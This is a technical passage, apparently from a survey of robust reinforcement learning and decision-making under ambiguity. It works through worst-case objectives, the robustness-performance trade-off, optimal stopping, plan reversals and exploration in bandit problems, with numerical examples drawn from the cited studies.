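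Gadot and colleagues prove that the worst-case Bellman equation does not account for links between the uncertain rewards in different states, just as it does not account for links between transitions. Their penalty does account for the links between rewards, but it depends on how often the agent visits each state. Changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, and so changes the penalties there. An update that improves one state at a time cannot allow for this.

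They therefore use a policy-gradient method, which updates all the states together. The method estimates the state-action frequencies as it learns and uses them to calculate the penalties. For small problems, they prove that the gap to the best robust policy shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

Gadot and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill and making a four-legged robot walk. In both tasks, the agent was penalized in a certain zone, and the zone's range changed after training. When the change was large, the robust agent beat both an ordinary agent and one trained on many versions of the zone. It also beat the ordinary agent under the original rewards, which suggests that the ordinary agent had not reached its optimum. They point out that penalties of this kind can improve training in general, so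 some of the gain may not be due to robustness.

### One run for every efficient policy

A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves its nominal or worst-case performance without lowering the other. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to find all the efficient combinations of the two, so that the designer can see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a point on it.

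Their method works with state-action frequencies instead of Q-values. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, the frequencies must satisfy

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The left side counts the discounted visits to $s'$, and the right side counts the starts there and the arrivals from other states. Any solution corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, so randomised policies are already included.

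Nominal performance is a linear function of the frequencies. Worst-case performance is the lowest of many linear functions, one for each possible reward function. If the designer mixes the frequencies of two policies, the worst case of the mixture is therefore at least as high as the same mixture of their worst cases. The curve of efficient scores therefore never bends inwards, so every efficient policy maximises $\lambda N + (1-\lambda) W$ for some $\lambda$. Conversely, if $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises this sum is efficient.

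At $\lambda = 0$, several policies can have the same worst-case performance but different nominal performance. Xu and Mannor's method starts from one with the highest nominal performance among them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) addresses similar ties when the transitions are uncertain. Abate, Badings and colleagues choose among the robust policies by how well each does when the transition probabilities are not fully adversarial, which takes only slightly more computation than finding a robust policy.

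When the designer has a list of possible reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the whole problem is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear:

$$\text{maximise } \lambda \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,t \quad \text{subject to } t \le \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \text{ for every } k,$$

together with the constraints on the frequencies. The variable $t$ can rise only as far as the lowest of the $K$ returns, so it ends up equal to the worst case. In the one-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the constraints are $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, $t \le x_1$ and $t \le x_2$. At $\lambda = 0$ the solution is $x_1 = x_2 = t = 5$, the equal mix that the Q-learner could not find. If the nominal rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, this policy scores 5 in the nominal model, against 7 for always taking the first action. The price of robustness is then 2 and the protection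 is 5.

If the possible rewards are given by linear inequalities instead of a list, a standard result called duality turns the adversary's choice into extra variables, so the problem is still a linear programme. Xu and Mannor assume that rewards in different states vary independently, but Grand-Clément shows that a robust learner's linear programme doesn't need this assumption. Without it, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

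Xu and Mannor trace the whole curve with a parametric version of the simplex method, whereas solving the programme separately for each $\lambda$ would give only a sample of it. The simplex method is a standard way to solve linear programmes by moving between neighbouring corners of the region that the constraints allow. The parametric version starts at the best corner for $\lambda = 0$, then makes the move that gains the most nominal performance per unit of worst-case performance lost.

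The courier's problem shows how this works. At $\lambda = 0$ the best route is the back lanes.

| Move from the back lanes to | Nominal gain | Worst-case loss | Gain per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Motorway | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Ring road | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The method moves to the main road at $\lambda = 1/3$, above which $2\lambda$ exceeds $1-\lambda$. From there, moving to the motorway gains 2 and loses 2, while moving to the ring road gains 1 and loses 1.5. The method therefore moves to the motorway at $\lambda = 1/2$ and stops there, because no move can raise nominal performance further.

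The run produced three corners, and mixtures of neighbouring corners give the rest of the curve. If the worst case must be at least 3, the best choice is the coin toss between the motorway and the main road, which has a nominal score of 9. Trying many values of $\lambda$ would not single out this mixture, because at $\lambda = 1/2$ it only ties with the two pure routes. In a problem with many steps, the agent can toss the coin once at the start and follow the chosen policy throughout. Tossing it again at every step generally gives different frequencies and different scores.

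The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice. The programme has a variable for every state and action, so a large neural network needs another approach. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) trains language models on a similar weighted sum, with one reward model for nominal performance and a collection of them for the worst case. Each choice of weight needs its own training run. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues extend the worst-case problem to objectives that are not linear in the frequencies, such as how widely an agent explores. They can guarantee the best solution when the learner optimises the frequencies directly in a small problem of a suitable form. For policies with general parameters, they guarantee only a point from which small adjustments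 bring no further improvement.

### When to replace a machine

Xu and Mannor tested their method on a machine that wears out over a fixed number of stages. At each stage the operator either pays a known cost to replace the machine or keeps it running, which may wear it by one more level. At the last level, the operator must replace it. The nominal running cost rises with wear, and so does the uncertainty about it. With $n$ levels, the running cost at level $h$ can differ from its nominal value by up to $2h/n$.

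The intervals are independent, so the worst case is always the highest running cost. A weight of $\lambda$ adds $(1-\lambda) \times 2h/n$ to the nominal running cost at level $h$. This addition grows with wear, so a more cautious operator has more reason to replace the machine early.

The two ends of the curve are as follows. The scores are costs, so lower is better.

| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
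|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\lambda = 1$ | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Robust, $\lambda = 0$ | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The robust policy raises the nominal cost by 1.97, or 12%, and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, also 12%. On average, each extra unit of nominal cost lowers the worst-case cost by 1.83 units. Because the curve is convex, the reduction per unit is at least this large near the ordinary policy and at most this large near the fully robust one. An operator who accepts only part of the increase in nominal cost therefore gets at least a proportional share of the reduction in worst-case cost.

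Xu and Mannor also drew the running costs at random from their intervals 300 times for each policy. They scored the results with an adjustable formula that can give the plain average or put more weight on expensive runs. At its most extreme setting, the score is within 1% of the cost of the most expensive of the 300 runs. Policies with $\lambda$ near 1 did well on the plain average but worse when expensive runs got more weight.

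The first result follows from the design, because the random costs average out to the nominal ones. For the same reason, the second result is about variation between runs. It suggests that a policy trained for the worst case can also suit someone who dislikes variable costs, but it doesn't show what happens when the nominal model is wrong.

### Why the method fails for uncertain transitions

The weighted sum becomes much harder to maximise when the transitions are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example. The agent first moves to state A or state B with equal probability. From B it always continues to state C. From A it goes straight to a reward of 10 in the nominal model, but to C in the worst case. The agent's only choice is at C, where a safe action gives a reward of 5 and a risky action gives 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

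Suppose nominal and worst-case performance have equal weight. If the agent reaches C through B, the risky action averages $(8+4)/2 = 6$, which is better than the safe action's 5. If it reaches C through A, the nominal model must be wrong, because in that model A never leads to C. Only the worst case matters then, so the safe action is better, with 5 compared to the risky action's 4. The best compromise therefore depends on how the agent reached C.

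| Policy at C | Nominal | Worst case | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after A, risky after B | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The policy with memory has the same nominal score as always taking the risky action and a better worst case. No policy without memory can match it, even by randomising. Such a policy would have to take the safe action half the time to guarantee 4.5, which would lower its nominal score to 8.25.

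An ordinary Q-learner stores one value for each action at C. It can't value the risky action at 6 on one route and 4 on the other, so it must choose the same action on both routes. More training doesn't help, because the state doesn't contain the information the choice requires.

The cause is that the two models disagree about how likely each route is. Let $\hat P(h)$ be the probability of a history $h$ in the nominal model and $P_w(h)$ its probability in the worst-case model. After that history, the weight that the agent should give to nominal performance is

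$$\lambda_h = \frac{\lambda\, \hat P(h)}{\lambda\, \hat P(h) + (1-\lambda)\, P_w(h)}.$$

After the agent reaches C through A, this weight is 0, and after it reaches C through B, the weight is still 0.5. When only the rewards are uncertain, each history has the same probability under both models, so the weight never changes and the agent doesn't need to remember its route. The weight also stays fixed if $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. In this example, the fully robust agent always takes the safe action at C and the ordinary agent can always take the risky one, so only an agent that compromises between them needs to remember its route.

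A designer could add the current value of $\lambda_h$ to the state. Here that means splitting C in two, but in a longer problem each history can lead to a different weight. Grand-Clément notes that even finding the policy with the highest average return across two models known in advance is NP-hard.

Another option is to consider only policies with one fixed action per state. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, compute efficient policies of this kind for the worst, average and best cases together. In Xu and Mannor's example, such a search would include "always safe" and "always risky" but miss the policy that is more robust than "always risky" without losing nominal performance.

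## How a worst-case objective changes waiting

Robust training can make an agent act earlier or later, depending on which costs are uncertain. In the machine-replacement problem, a more cautious operator had more reason to replace the machine early, because the running costs were uncertain and the replacement cost was known. If the operator had known the running costs but been unsure of the price of a new machine, caution would have favoured keeping the old one.

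In an optimal stopping problem, the agent at each step either accepts the current offer, which ends the task, or waits for a better one. Its reservation value is the lowest offer worth accepting now. A value-based learner already stores this number, because it is the Q-value of waiting.

### One offer at a time

Suppose an agent gets one offer per step, and an offer it refuses lapses. Each future offer is 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The next step brings either a 10, which the agent takes, or a 0, after which it waits again. The value of waiting, $W$, therefore satisfies

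$$W = 0.9\,\bigl[\,10p + (1-p)\,W\,\bigr], \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the reservation value is 8.18. If the designer thinks $p$ may be as low as 0.2, the robust agent plans for 0.2, and its reservation value falls to 6.43.

When offered a sure 7, the ordinary agent refuses and the robust agent accepts. By accepting, the robust agent loses 1.18 if $p$ is 0.5 and gains 0.57 if $p$ is 0.2. Like the agent that abstains in the coin game, it has taken the option with the known payoff.

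In the next case, the uncertainty is in the current offer, which is nominally worth 9 but could be worth only 6, while $p$ is known to be 0.5. The ordinary agent accepts because 9 is more than 8.18, the expected value of waiting. The robust agent compares 6 with 8.18, so this time it is the one that waits. Waiting lowers nominal performance by 0.82 and raises the worst case by 2.18.

Both results follow from one comparison. Let $A$ be the nominal value of accepting and $W$ the nominal value of waiting, and let $d_A$ and $d_W$ be the amounts by which their worst cases fall short of these. The ordinary agent accepts when $A > W$, and the robust agent when

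$$A - d_A > W - d_W.$$

Robustness therefore favours waiting if $d_A$ is larger than $d_W$, and accepting if it is smaller. It moves the agent away from the option with the larger drop in worst-case value, which may not be the one with the wider range of models. For example, if $p$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1, the range would be wide, but $d_W$ would be zero and the robust agent would behave like the ordinary one.

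Often the same uncertainty affects both accepting and waiting. Suppose every offer could turn out to be worth 3 less than it appears, and $p$ is 0.5. Accepting now loses 3 in the worst case, while waiting loses only 2.45 because the loss comes later and is discounted. The lowest nominal offer that the robust agent accepts therefore rises from 8.18 to 8.73, so it waits a little longer.

More variation in offers makes waiting more attractive, while doubt about how often good offers come makes it less attractive to a robust agent. If every future offer were exactly 5, the reservation value would be 4.5. If offers were instead 10 or 0 with equal probability, their average would still be 5, but the reservation value would rise to 8.18 because the agent can refuse the bad ones.

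For problems with many steps, *Optimal stopping under ambiguity* extends backward induction to sets of models that keep the agent's plans consistent over time. The agent computes the worst-case value at each step, working back from the last one. It then stops waiting when the current payoff equals the worst-case value for that step.

### When acting settles the matter

Nishimura and Ozaki (2004) showed in *Search and Knightian uncertainty* that an unemployed worker who loses confidence in the job market lowers their reservation wage and so stops searching sooner. Economists use "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" to mean not knowing the probabilities.

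In a simple version of their model, a job pays the same known wage forever, and the adversary may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the wage distribution with any other distribution. The worst replacement consists entirely of the lowest wage. The reservation wage $R$ then satisfies

$$R = c + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma} \int_R^b \bigl[1 - F(x)\bigr]\,dx,$$

where $c$ is unemployment benefit, $b$ is the highest possible wage and $F(x)$ is the nominal probability of an offer of at most $x$. The integral is the average amount by which a new offer exceeds $R$, counting offers below $R$ as zero. If wages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, there is no benefit and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reservation wage is 62.7 without uncertainty, 61.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 51.9 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. An accepted wage is certain, so all the uncertainty falls on waiting.

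*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives a simple investment example. A project costs 145 and is worth 100 now, and in each of two periods its value rises or falls by half. The discount factor is 0.2. After one rise the project is worth 150, so investing then earns 5, while investing after a second rise, to 225, would earn 80. If the chance of a rise is one half, waiting is worth $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 8$, and the ordinary investor waits. If the chance could be as low as a quarter, the worst-case value of waiting is 4, and the robust investor invests after the first rise.

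Whenever the payoff from stopping is known, the ordinary agent waits in every situation where the robust agent waits, and possibly in others. Alvarez and Christensen (2019) prove this in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*. The robust agent waits when the worst-case value of the problem is more than the payoff from stopping now. Adding models cannot raise the worst-case value, so the nominal value must also be more than that payoff, and the ordinary agent waits too.

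Their own problem has two uncertain quantities, such as the prices $X$ and $Y$ of two assets, and the adversary can shift the growth rate of each. They simplify it by measuring everything in units of $Y$. This makes the growth rate of $Y$ part of the discount rate, so the adversary partly controls how heavily the agent discounts the future. If the agent can swap $Y$ for $X$, $Y$ grows faster in the worst case. That lowers the effective discount rate, which alone would encourage waiting, but it also makes $X$ grow more slowly relative to $Y$, and the agent still stops sooner overall.

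The worst-case model can also change as prices move. If the payoff is the gap between the two prices, the most damaging model lowers $X$ and raises $Y$ when $X$ is far above $Y$, and does the opposite when $Y$ is far above $X$. An evaluator who tests such an agent under one fixed bad model could therefore miss its worst case.

### When acting begins the uncertainty

A factory earns its investor profits over years rather than a known sum on the day it opens, and these profits may be the most uncertain part of the problem. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty makes waiting more likely in this case, the opposite of their result for job search.

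In their two-period example, a factory costs 100 and earns 30 this year. Next year it earns 150 in a boom and 50 in a slump. With a boom probability of 0.5, next year's expected earnings are 100, so with no interest, building now is worth $30 - 100 + 100 = 30$. A firm that waits will build only in a boom, so waiting is worth $0.5 \times (150 - 100) = 25$, and the ordinary firm builds now.

If the boom probability could be as low as 0.3, building now is worth 10 in the worst case and waiting is worth 15, so the robust firm waits. The fall to 0.3 lowers the value of building by 20 but the value of waiting by only 10, because a firm that has built earns 100 less in a slump than in a boom, while a firm that has waited misses only the 50 it would have earned by building in the boom.

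Their main model runs in continuous time, with profits that grow at an uncertain average rate. In this model, doubt about growth can raise or lower the threshold for investing, depending on the type of payoff. Suppose the investment costs 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, the volatility of profits is 20%, and profits are expected to grow by 2% a year but might not grow at all. Because of that doubt, the lowest yearly profit at which the firm invests rises from 14.5 to 15.6. If the firm instead received a lump sum of known current value, the same doubt about its future growth would lower the smallest acceptable sum from 181 to 156.

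Miao and Wang explain the two results by whether uncertainty ends when the agent acts. They compare an investor who receives the project's current value once with one who receives its current and all later profits. The following thresholds come from their formulas, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. The investment costs 50 in the first case and 500 in the second, so that the ordinary investor's threshold is the same in both.

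| Share $\varepsilon$ the adversary may replace | Threshold if acting ends the uncertainty | Threshold if profits stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 0.05 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| 0.10 | 75.1 | 95.7 |

In the second case, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.10 lowers the value of investing by 45 and the value of waiting by about 25. Above $\varepsilon$ of about 0.11, the investor never invests. In the first case, the threshold keeps falling as $\varepsilon$ grows, and it reaches the cost of 50 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The investor then expects nothing from waiting and takes any profit available now.

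The effects also differ greatly in size. With these numbers, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 lowers one threshold by less than 1 and raises the other by almost 20. A designer who tests a robust agent only on problems with known payoffs could easily conclude that the effect on waiting is negligible.

For a firm that is losing money, acting means closing down. Miao and Wang find that doubt about future profits makes the firm close sooner if it knows what it will get for its assets, while doubt about that amount alone makes it stay open longer. When the firm doubts both, either effect can be larger. They suggest that uncertainty about demand might explain quick exits by information technology firms, but they don't test this on data.

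### Option prices and the best case

*Robust Multiple Stopping* (Laeven, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2021) calculates when to exercise financial options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. It finds that more uncertainty delays exercise for both types of option. This seems to break the rule, because the payoff from exercising is known at the time, so more uncertainty should lead to earlier exercise.

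They use the opposite objective, taking the highest value over the set of models, whereas the robust agent here plans for the lowest. The highest value is the worst case for the seller of the option, who must pay whatever the holder gains. An option to buy a stock at its current price of 100 within three years is worth 7.98 without uncertainty, and 9.41 if the stock's yearly growth rate could be off by two percentage points in either direction. Uncertainty makes the option more valuable to keep, so the holder in their model needs a higher stock price before exercising.

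In the offer example, suppose $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that plans for the highest value uses $p = 0.8$ and has a reservation value of 8.78, so it refuses a sure 8.5 that the ordinary agent would accept. The rule holds with the direction reversed, so planning for the best case moves an agent towards the more uncertain option.

More uncertainty can lengthen the search even when an agent is only partly optimistic. Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, model an agent that gives the best case some weight and the worst case the rest. In the job-search example with wages from 0 to 100, this happens once the weight on the best case is above about 0.19. At a discount factor of 0.99, a weight of about 0.07 is enough. A patient worker already has a reservation wage near the top of the range, so even a small weight on an exceptional offer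 has a large effect on the value of waiting.

### A search experiment with people

*An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2015) tested the job-search prediction on 44 students at Osaka University. In each game, a computer offered a student up to 20 random amounts between 1 and 3,000 points, one at a time. The student could accept an offer and stop, or refuse it and lose it for good. In some games the students knew that all amounts were equally likely. In others they knew only the range, and the experimenters told them that the distribution might change every round. The distribution was the same in both, so any difference in behaviour came from what the students knew.

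Estimating people's thresholds from when they stop gives averages that are too high in later rounds, because people with low thresholds leave early and those still searching are unusually demanding. Asano and colleagues therefore also ran games in which each student entered a threshold for all 20 rounds before the search began, and the computer then followed these instructions.

Across all students, the thresholds did not differ significantly between known and unknown distributions. Among students whose choices in the ordinary games matched the thresholds they had entered, not knowing the distribution lowered the threshold by about 54 points on average. Nishimura and Ozaki predict a decrease, but this evidence for it is weak because the effect appears only in a selected part of a small sample, and 54 points is less than 2% of the range. In the model, a risk-neutral searcher would lower the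 threshold that much at an $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.005.

*An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011), an earlier report on the experiment, also found the effect only in students who disliked risk, although the model predicts it regardless of attitude to risk. Some of these students may have reacted to the word "unknown" without planning for a worst case.

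### Plans that the agent later abandons

The discussion so far assumes that the agent carries out its original plan. A worst-case planner that reconsiders as time passes may abandon that plan, because the worst model for the rest of the task can differ from the worst model for the whole task.

*Timing decisions under model uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) studies a start-up that improves its product while a rival may launch first. Suppose the start-up can launch now, in one month or in two months, and has two models. In the first, the market is small and there is no rival, so launching pays 4 now, 5 in one month or 6 in two. In the second, the market is large and launching first pays 10, 12 or 14 at those times, but in each month of waiting the rival launches first with probability one half, and the start-up then earns nothing.

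| Launch | Value today, small market | Value today, large market | Worst case today | Worst case after a month without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 | 10 | 4 | – |
| After one month | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| After two months | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

Today the best plan is to launch after one month. But if that month passes without a rival, launching then has a worst case of 5, while waiting another month has a worst case of 6, because the value under the large-market model is now $0.5 \times 14 = 7$. The start-up therefore waits again and launches after two months. Evaluated today, that plan has a worst case of 3.5, which is lower than the worst case of launching immediately.

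The change happens because the start-up has already survived one month. At the start, two months of risk from the rival made the large market the worst case for a late launch. With only one month of risk left, the small market becomes the worst case. The small-market model has no rival, so the start-up sees no danger in waiting.

A forward-looking planner anticipates that it won't launch after one month, so it chooses between 4 now and 3.5 later, and launches immediately. Auster and Kellner show that such pre-emptive action is a general feature of these problems. The planner acts even though it would prefer to wait a little, because it can't rely on its later self to stop in time.

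If the payoff from acting is known and only the time limit is uncertain, the agent can instead act earlier than it planned, because it acts as soon as acting is optimal under at least one of its models. At each moment it plans for the model with the highest risk that time will run out in the next moment, although no single model may have that much risk throughout. If the same model has the highest risk at every moment, the agent acts when it planned to.

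A very small amount of doubt about the payoff switches a short-sighted planner from acting too early to waiting too long, but changes a forward-looking planner's behaviour only slightly. Dropping models that fit the record badly doesn't fully solve the problem. Auster and Kellner find that it strengthens the short-term reason to wait, because a long wait without a rival is evidence against the models with dangerous rivals.

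Rectangular sets prevent these reversals because they let the adversary combine parts of different models. In the start-up example, it could combine the rival from the large-market model with the payoff from the small-market model. Launching after one month would then be worth $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ today, so the agent would launch at once and never have a plan to abandon. It would, however, give up the guarantee of 5 that it could have had by committing to launch after one month. The robust Q-learners described earlier use rectangular sets and so avoid reversals, but a planner that re-solves its worst-case problem at every step over a list of complete scenarios can still reverse its plans.

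Rectangularity ensures that an agent will stick to its plan only if the agent looks purely at the worst case or purely at the best. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, point out that an agent using a weighted mix of the two can end up abandoning its plan even with a rectangular set. They look instead for policies that the agent will have no reason to abandon later. In their investment example, where the payoff from stopping is known, agents that put more weight on the worst case are more eager to stop.

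### Testing a trained agent for changed patience

An agent's average waiting time is a poor measure of its patience because it depends on which offers happened to arrive and doesn't show whether the agent would have refused slightly better ones. A tester can instead place the agent in a chosen state, vary the current offer and record the lowest one it accepts. As in the students' experiment, the tester should do this at every step of the task, including steps the agent rarely reaches because it usually stops earlier. Values learned from so few visits may be wrong, so a low threshold at those steps may reflect poor training rather than impatience.

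In the offer example, a correctly trained robust agent should have the following thresholds, depending on where the uncertainty lies. The chance of a 10 is nominally 0.5 but may be as low as 0.2 when it is uncertain. An uncertain offer may be worth 3 less than it appears.

| What is uncertain | Lowest nominal offer, ordinary agent | Lowest nominal offer, robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.18 | 8.18 |
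| Chance of a 10 | 8.18 | 6.43 |
| Current offer | 8.18 | 11.18 |
| Current offer and chance of a 10 | 8.18 | 9.43 |
| All offers, now and later | 8.18 | 8.73 |

An agent whose threshold is low in every row has become impatient in general, which a worst-case objective doesn't explain. The designer may have set the robust learner's discount factor too low. Some robust learners also take the lowest of several noisy estimates, which can lower their estimate of the value of waiting.

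Testing only the second row would not separate these causes, because an ordinary agent with a discount factor of about 0.78 has the same reservation value there, 6.43, as a robust agent with a discount factor of 0.9. The tester can tell them apart by guaranteeing a reward of 10 at the next step. The robust agent should value waiting at 9 and the ordinary agent at 7.8, so only the ordinary agent should accept an offer of 8.5. This test works only if the reward stays certain under every model in the uncertainty set, which is true of a Kullback-Leibler ball but may not be true of a Wasserstein ball.

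For an agent that replans, the tester should also record the agent's complete plan at the start of each run, including what it would do after each possible event, and compare this with when the agent actually stops. The complete plan is needed because random events can justify a change in stopping time. If the agent repeatedly waits past a point where its original plan was to stop, widening the uncertainty set is unlikely to help. The designer can instead make the set rectangular, have the agent commit to its first plan, or have it account for its own later choices when planning.

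A changed threshold isn't a fault in itself. Whether the agent should accept the sure 7 depends on how seriously the designer takes the possibility that $p$ is 0.2. The agent might also learn $p$ by watching a few offers, and none of these thresholds accounts for that reason to wait.

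## How a worst-case objective changes exploring

Exploring means taking an action partly to learn from its outcome. During training, an agent can explore as freely as the simulator allows, because a simulated crash wastes only computing time, whereas every failed trial after deployment has real consequences. Worst-case objectives mainly discourage exploring after deployment, but they can also harm training if the learner collects its data by following its own cautious policy.

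### What one trial is worth

Suppose a deployed agent chooses between two options at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. The known option always pays 0.5, so using it forever is worth 5. The unknown option either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and one trial reveals which.

Let $q$ be the chance that the unknown option is good. If it is, the agent keeps using it and earns 10 in total. If it is bad, the agent earns nothing on the first step and then goes back to the known option, which is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Trying the unknown option is therefore worth

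$$10q + 4.5(1-q) = 4.5 + 5.5q,$$

which is more than 5 when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent with only one step left would need $q$ to be above 0.5. The threshold is so much lower here because a bad trial costs 0.5 once, while a good one adds 0.5 at every step from then on.

If the nominal $q$ is 0.3, trying is worth 6.15 and the ordinary agent explores. If the designer thinks $q$ could be as low as 0.05, trying is worth only 4.775 in the worst case, so the robust agent stays with the known option. Compared with exploring, staying loses 1.15 if $q$ is 0.3 and gains 0.225 if $q$ is 0.05. The robust agent also never collects the evidence that could show its caution is unnecessary, so it may remain cautious forever.

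This result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold for $q$ falls to about 0.01, and the same robust agent explores.

### When the adversary can change the answer

So far, the unknown option has stayed good or bad once the agent has tried it. If the adversary instead chooses afresh at every step, so that the option gives a reward of 1 with probability at least $q$ whatever happened before, a good trial is no evidence about the next one. In the worst case each trial is worth $q$, so the agent explores only if $q$ is above 0.5. With $q = 0.4$, the agent never tries the option, although trying it would be worth at least 6.7 if the option could not change.

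A designer can accidentally create this problem by using a rectangular uncertainty set with a state that doesn't record the result of the trial. In this example, adding three labels to the state (untried, good and bad) fixes the problem. The adversary can then choose $q$ only while the option is untried, and the worst-case Bellman equation again gives $4.5 + 5.5q$.

Recording the results is not always enough when they are unreliable. For example, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.55 or guess which of two factories made a part, earning 1 if it is right. The chance that factory A made the part is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent can first run a test that is right 75% of the time, which takes 0.13 off its reward. If it follows the test, it earns $0.75 - 0.13 = 0.62$ on average, whatever the true chance is. Without the test, an ordinary agent expects at most 0.60, so it runs the test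 for every chance in the range.

A rectangular set lets the adversary use a different starting chance after each result. If the test points to factory A, the adversary uses 0.4, so the chance that the test is right is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.75}{0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.25} = 0.67.$$

If the test points to factory B, the adversary uses 0.6, with the same effect. The test then appears to be worth only $0.67 - 0.13 = 0.54$, so the robust agent takes the sure 0.55.

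*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) proves that this can happen in a continuous version of the problem, where an agent watches a noisy signal and its reward falls the longer it watches. The agent stops whenever an ordinary agent would stop under every starting belief in the set, but it may also stop when all those ordinary agents would continue. A designer therefore can't predict its behaviour by running an ordinary agent with each belief.

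In one application, the agent can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on an urn with unknown proportions, and can first pay to learn about the second urn. When the uncertainty is large enough, the agent chooses not to learn and bets on the known urn. If it chooses to learn, it never bets on the known urn afterwards.

### Choosing among several uncertain options

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For the ordinary agent, a classic result reduces each option to one number, its Gittins index. This is the guaranteed payment per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The agent always takes the option with the highest index.

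In the two-option example, a sure payment of $m$ per step is worth $10m$, so the index satisfies

$$10m = 10q + (1-q) \times 9m, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \frac{10q}{1+9q}.$$

At $q = 0.3$ the index is 0.81, far above the option's average payoff of 0.3, because the agent can abandon a bad option. At $q = 0.05$ the index is 0.34.

*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that the index rule still works for an agent that plans for the worst of several beliefs. The agent's incentive to try an option falls with the uncertainty about that option and rises with the uncertainty about the others. In the example, the robust agent prefers the familiar option, which is known to pay 0.5 per step, to the unknown one, which has an index of 0.34. If the familiar option might pay only 0.3 per step, the same agent would try the unknown one.

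The robust index can't be higher than the lowest ordinary index over the beliefs in the set. Li gives a case where it is strictly lower, so a robust agent can explore less than even the most pessimistic ordinary agent. Li suggests this kind of uncertainty might explain why people try too few new technologies and products.

An agent can be reluctant to explore and still value information highly. Anderson (2012) predicted that people who dislike unknown probabilities would undervalue experimenting but pay more than others to be told an option's true average payoff. In a laboratory experiment with six two-option problems, participants valued experimenting significantly less than was optimal and were willing to pay significantly more than was optimal to learn the true average.

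The two-option example can produce the same pattern. An agent told in advance whether the unknown option is good would earn $5 + 5q$ on average. At $q = 0.3$ this is 6.5, and the ordinary agent already expects 6.15 from exploring, so the information is worth 0.35 to it. If $q$ could be as low as 0.08, the robust agent would not explore, but the information would be worth 0.40 to it. At a lower limit of 0.05 the information would be worth only 0.25, so whether the pattern appears depends on the values chosen.

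Impatience could also stop an agent from exploring. But an impatient ordinary agent with $q = 0.3$ would never pay more than 0.35 here, whatever its discount factor. Offering to sell an agent the answer can therefore sometimes show whether it avoids a trial because of pessimism or impatience.

Pourbabaee (2020), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, studies an agent choosing between a known option and an uncertain one, whose results include noise with an unknown distribution. The agent takes the uncertain option only when its belief that the option is good exceeds a threshold, which rises with the agent's dislike of uncertainty. In a two-period example, the known option pays 1 and the uncertain one pays 0 or 2, plus noise whose average could be $-0.5$ or $0.5$. In the last period, the agent chooses the uncertain option only if it believes the probability that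 the option is good is above 0.75. If the noise averaged zero, the threshold would be 0.5.

Pourbabaee also finds that adding a reliable source of information, such as an expert, raises the threshold further and so makes the agent more conservative. The change need not mean that the agent fears the option more. If a free report in the two-option example reveals the answer after one step, waiting for it with the known option is worth

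$$0.5 + 0.9\,(5 + 5q) = 5 + 4.5q.$$

For both ordinary and robust agents, trying at once is better only if $q$ is above 0.5, because the agent has another way to learn that loses less reward.

### Searching too long or stopping too soon

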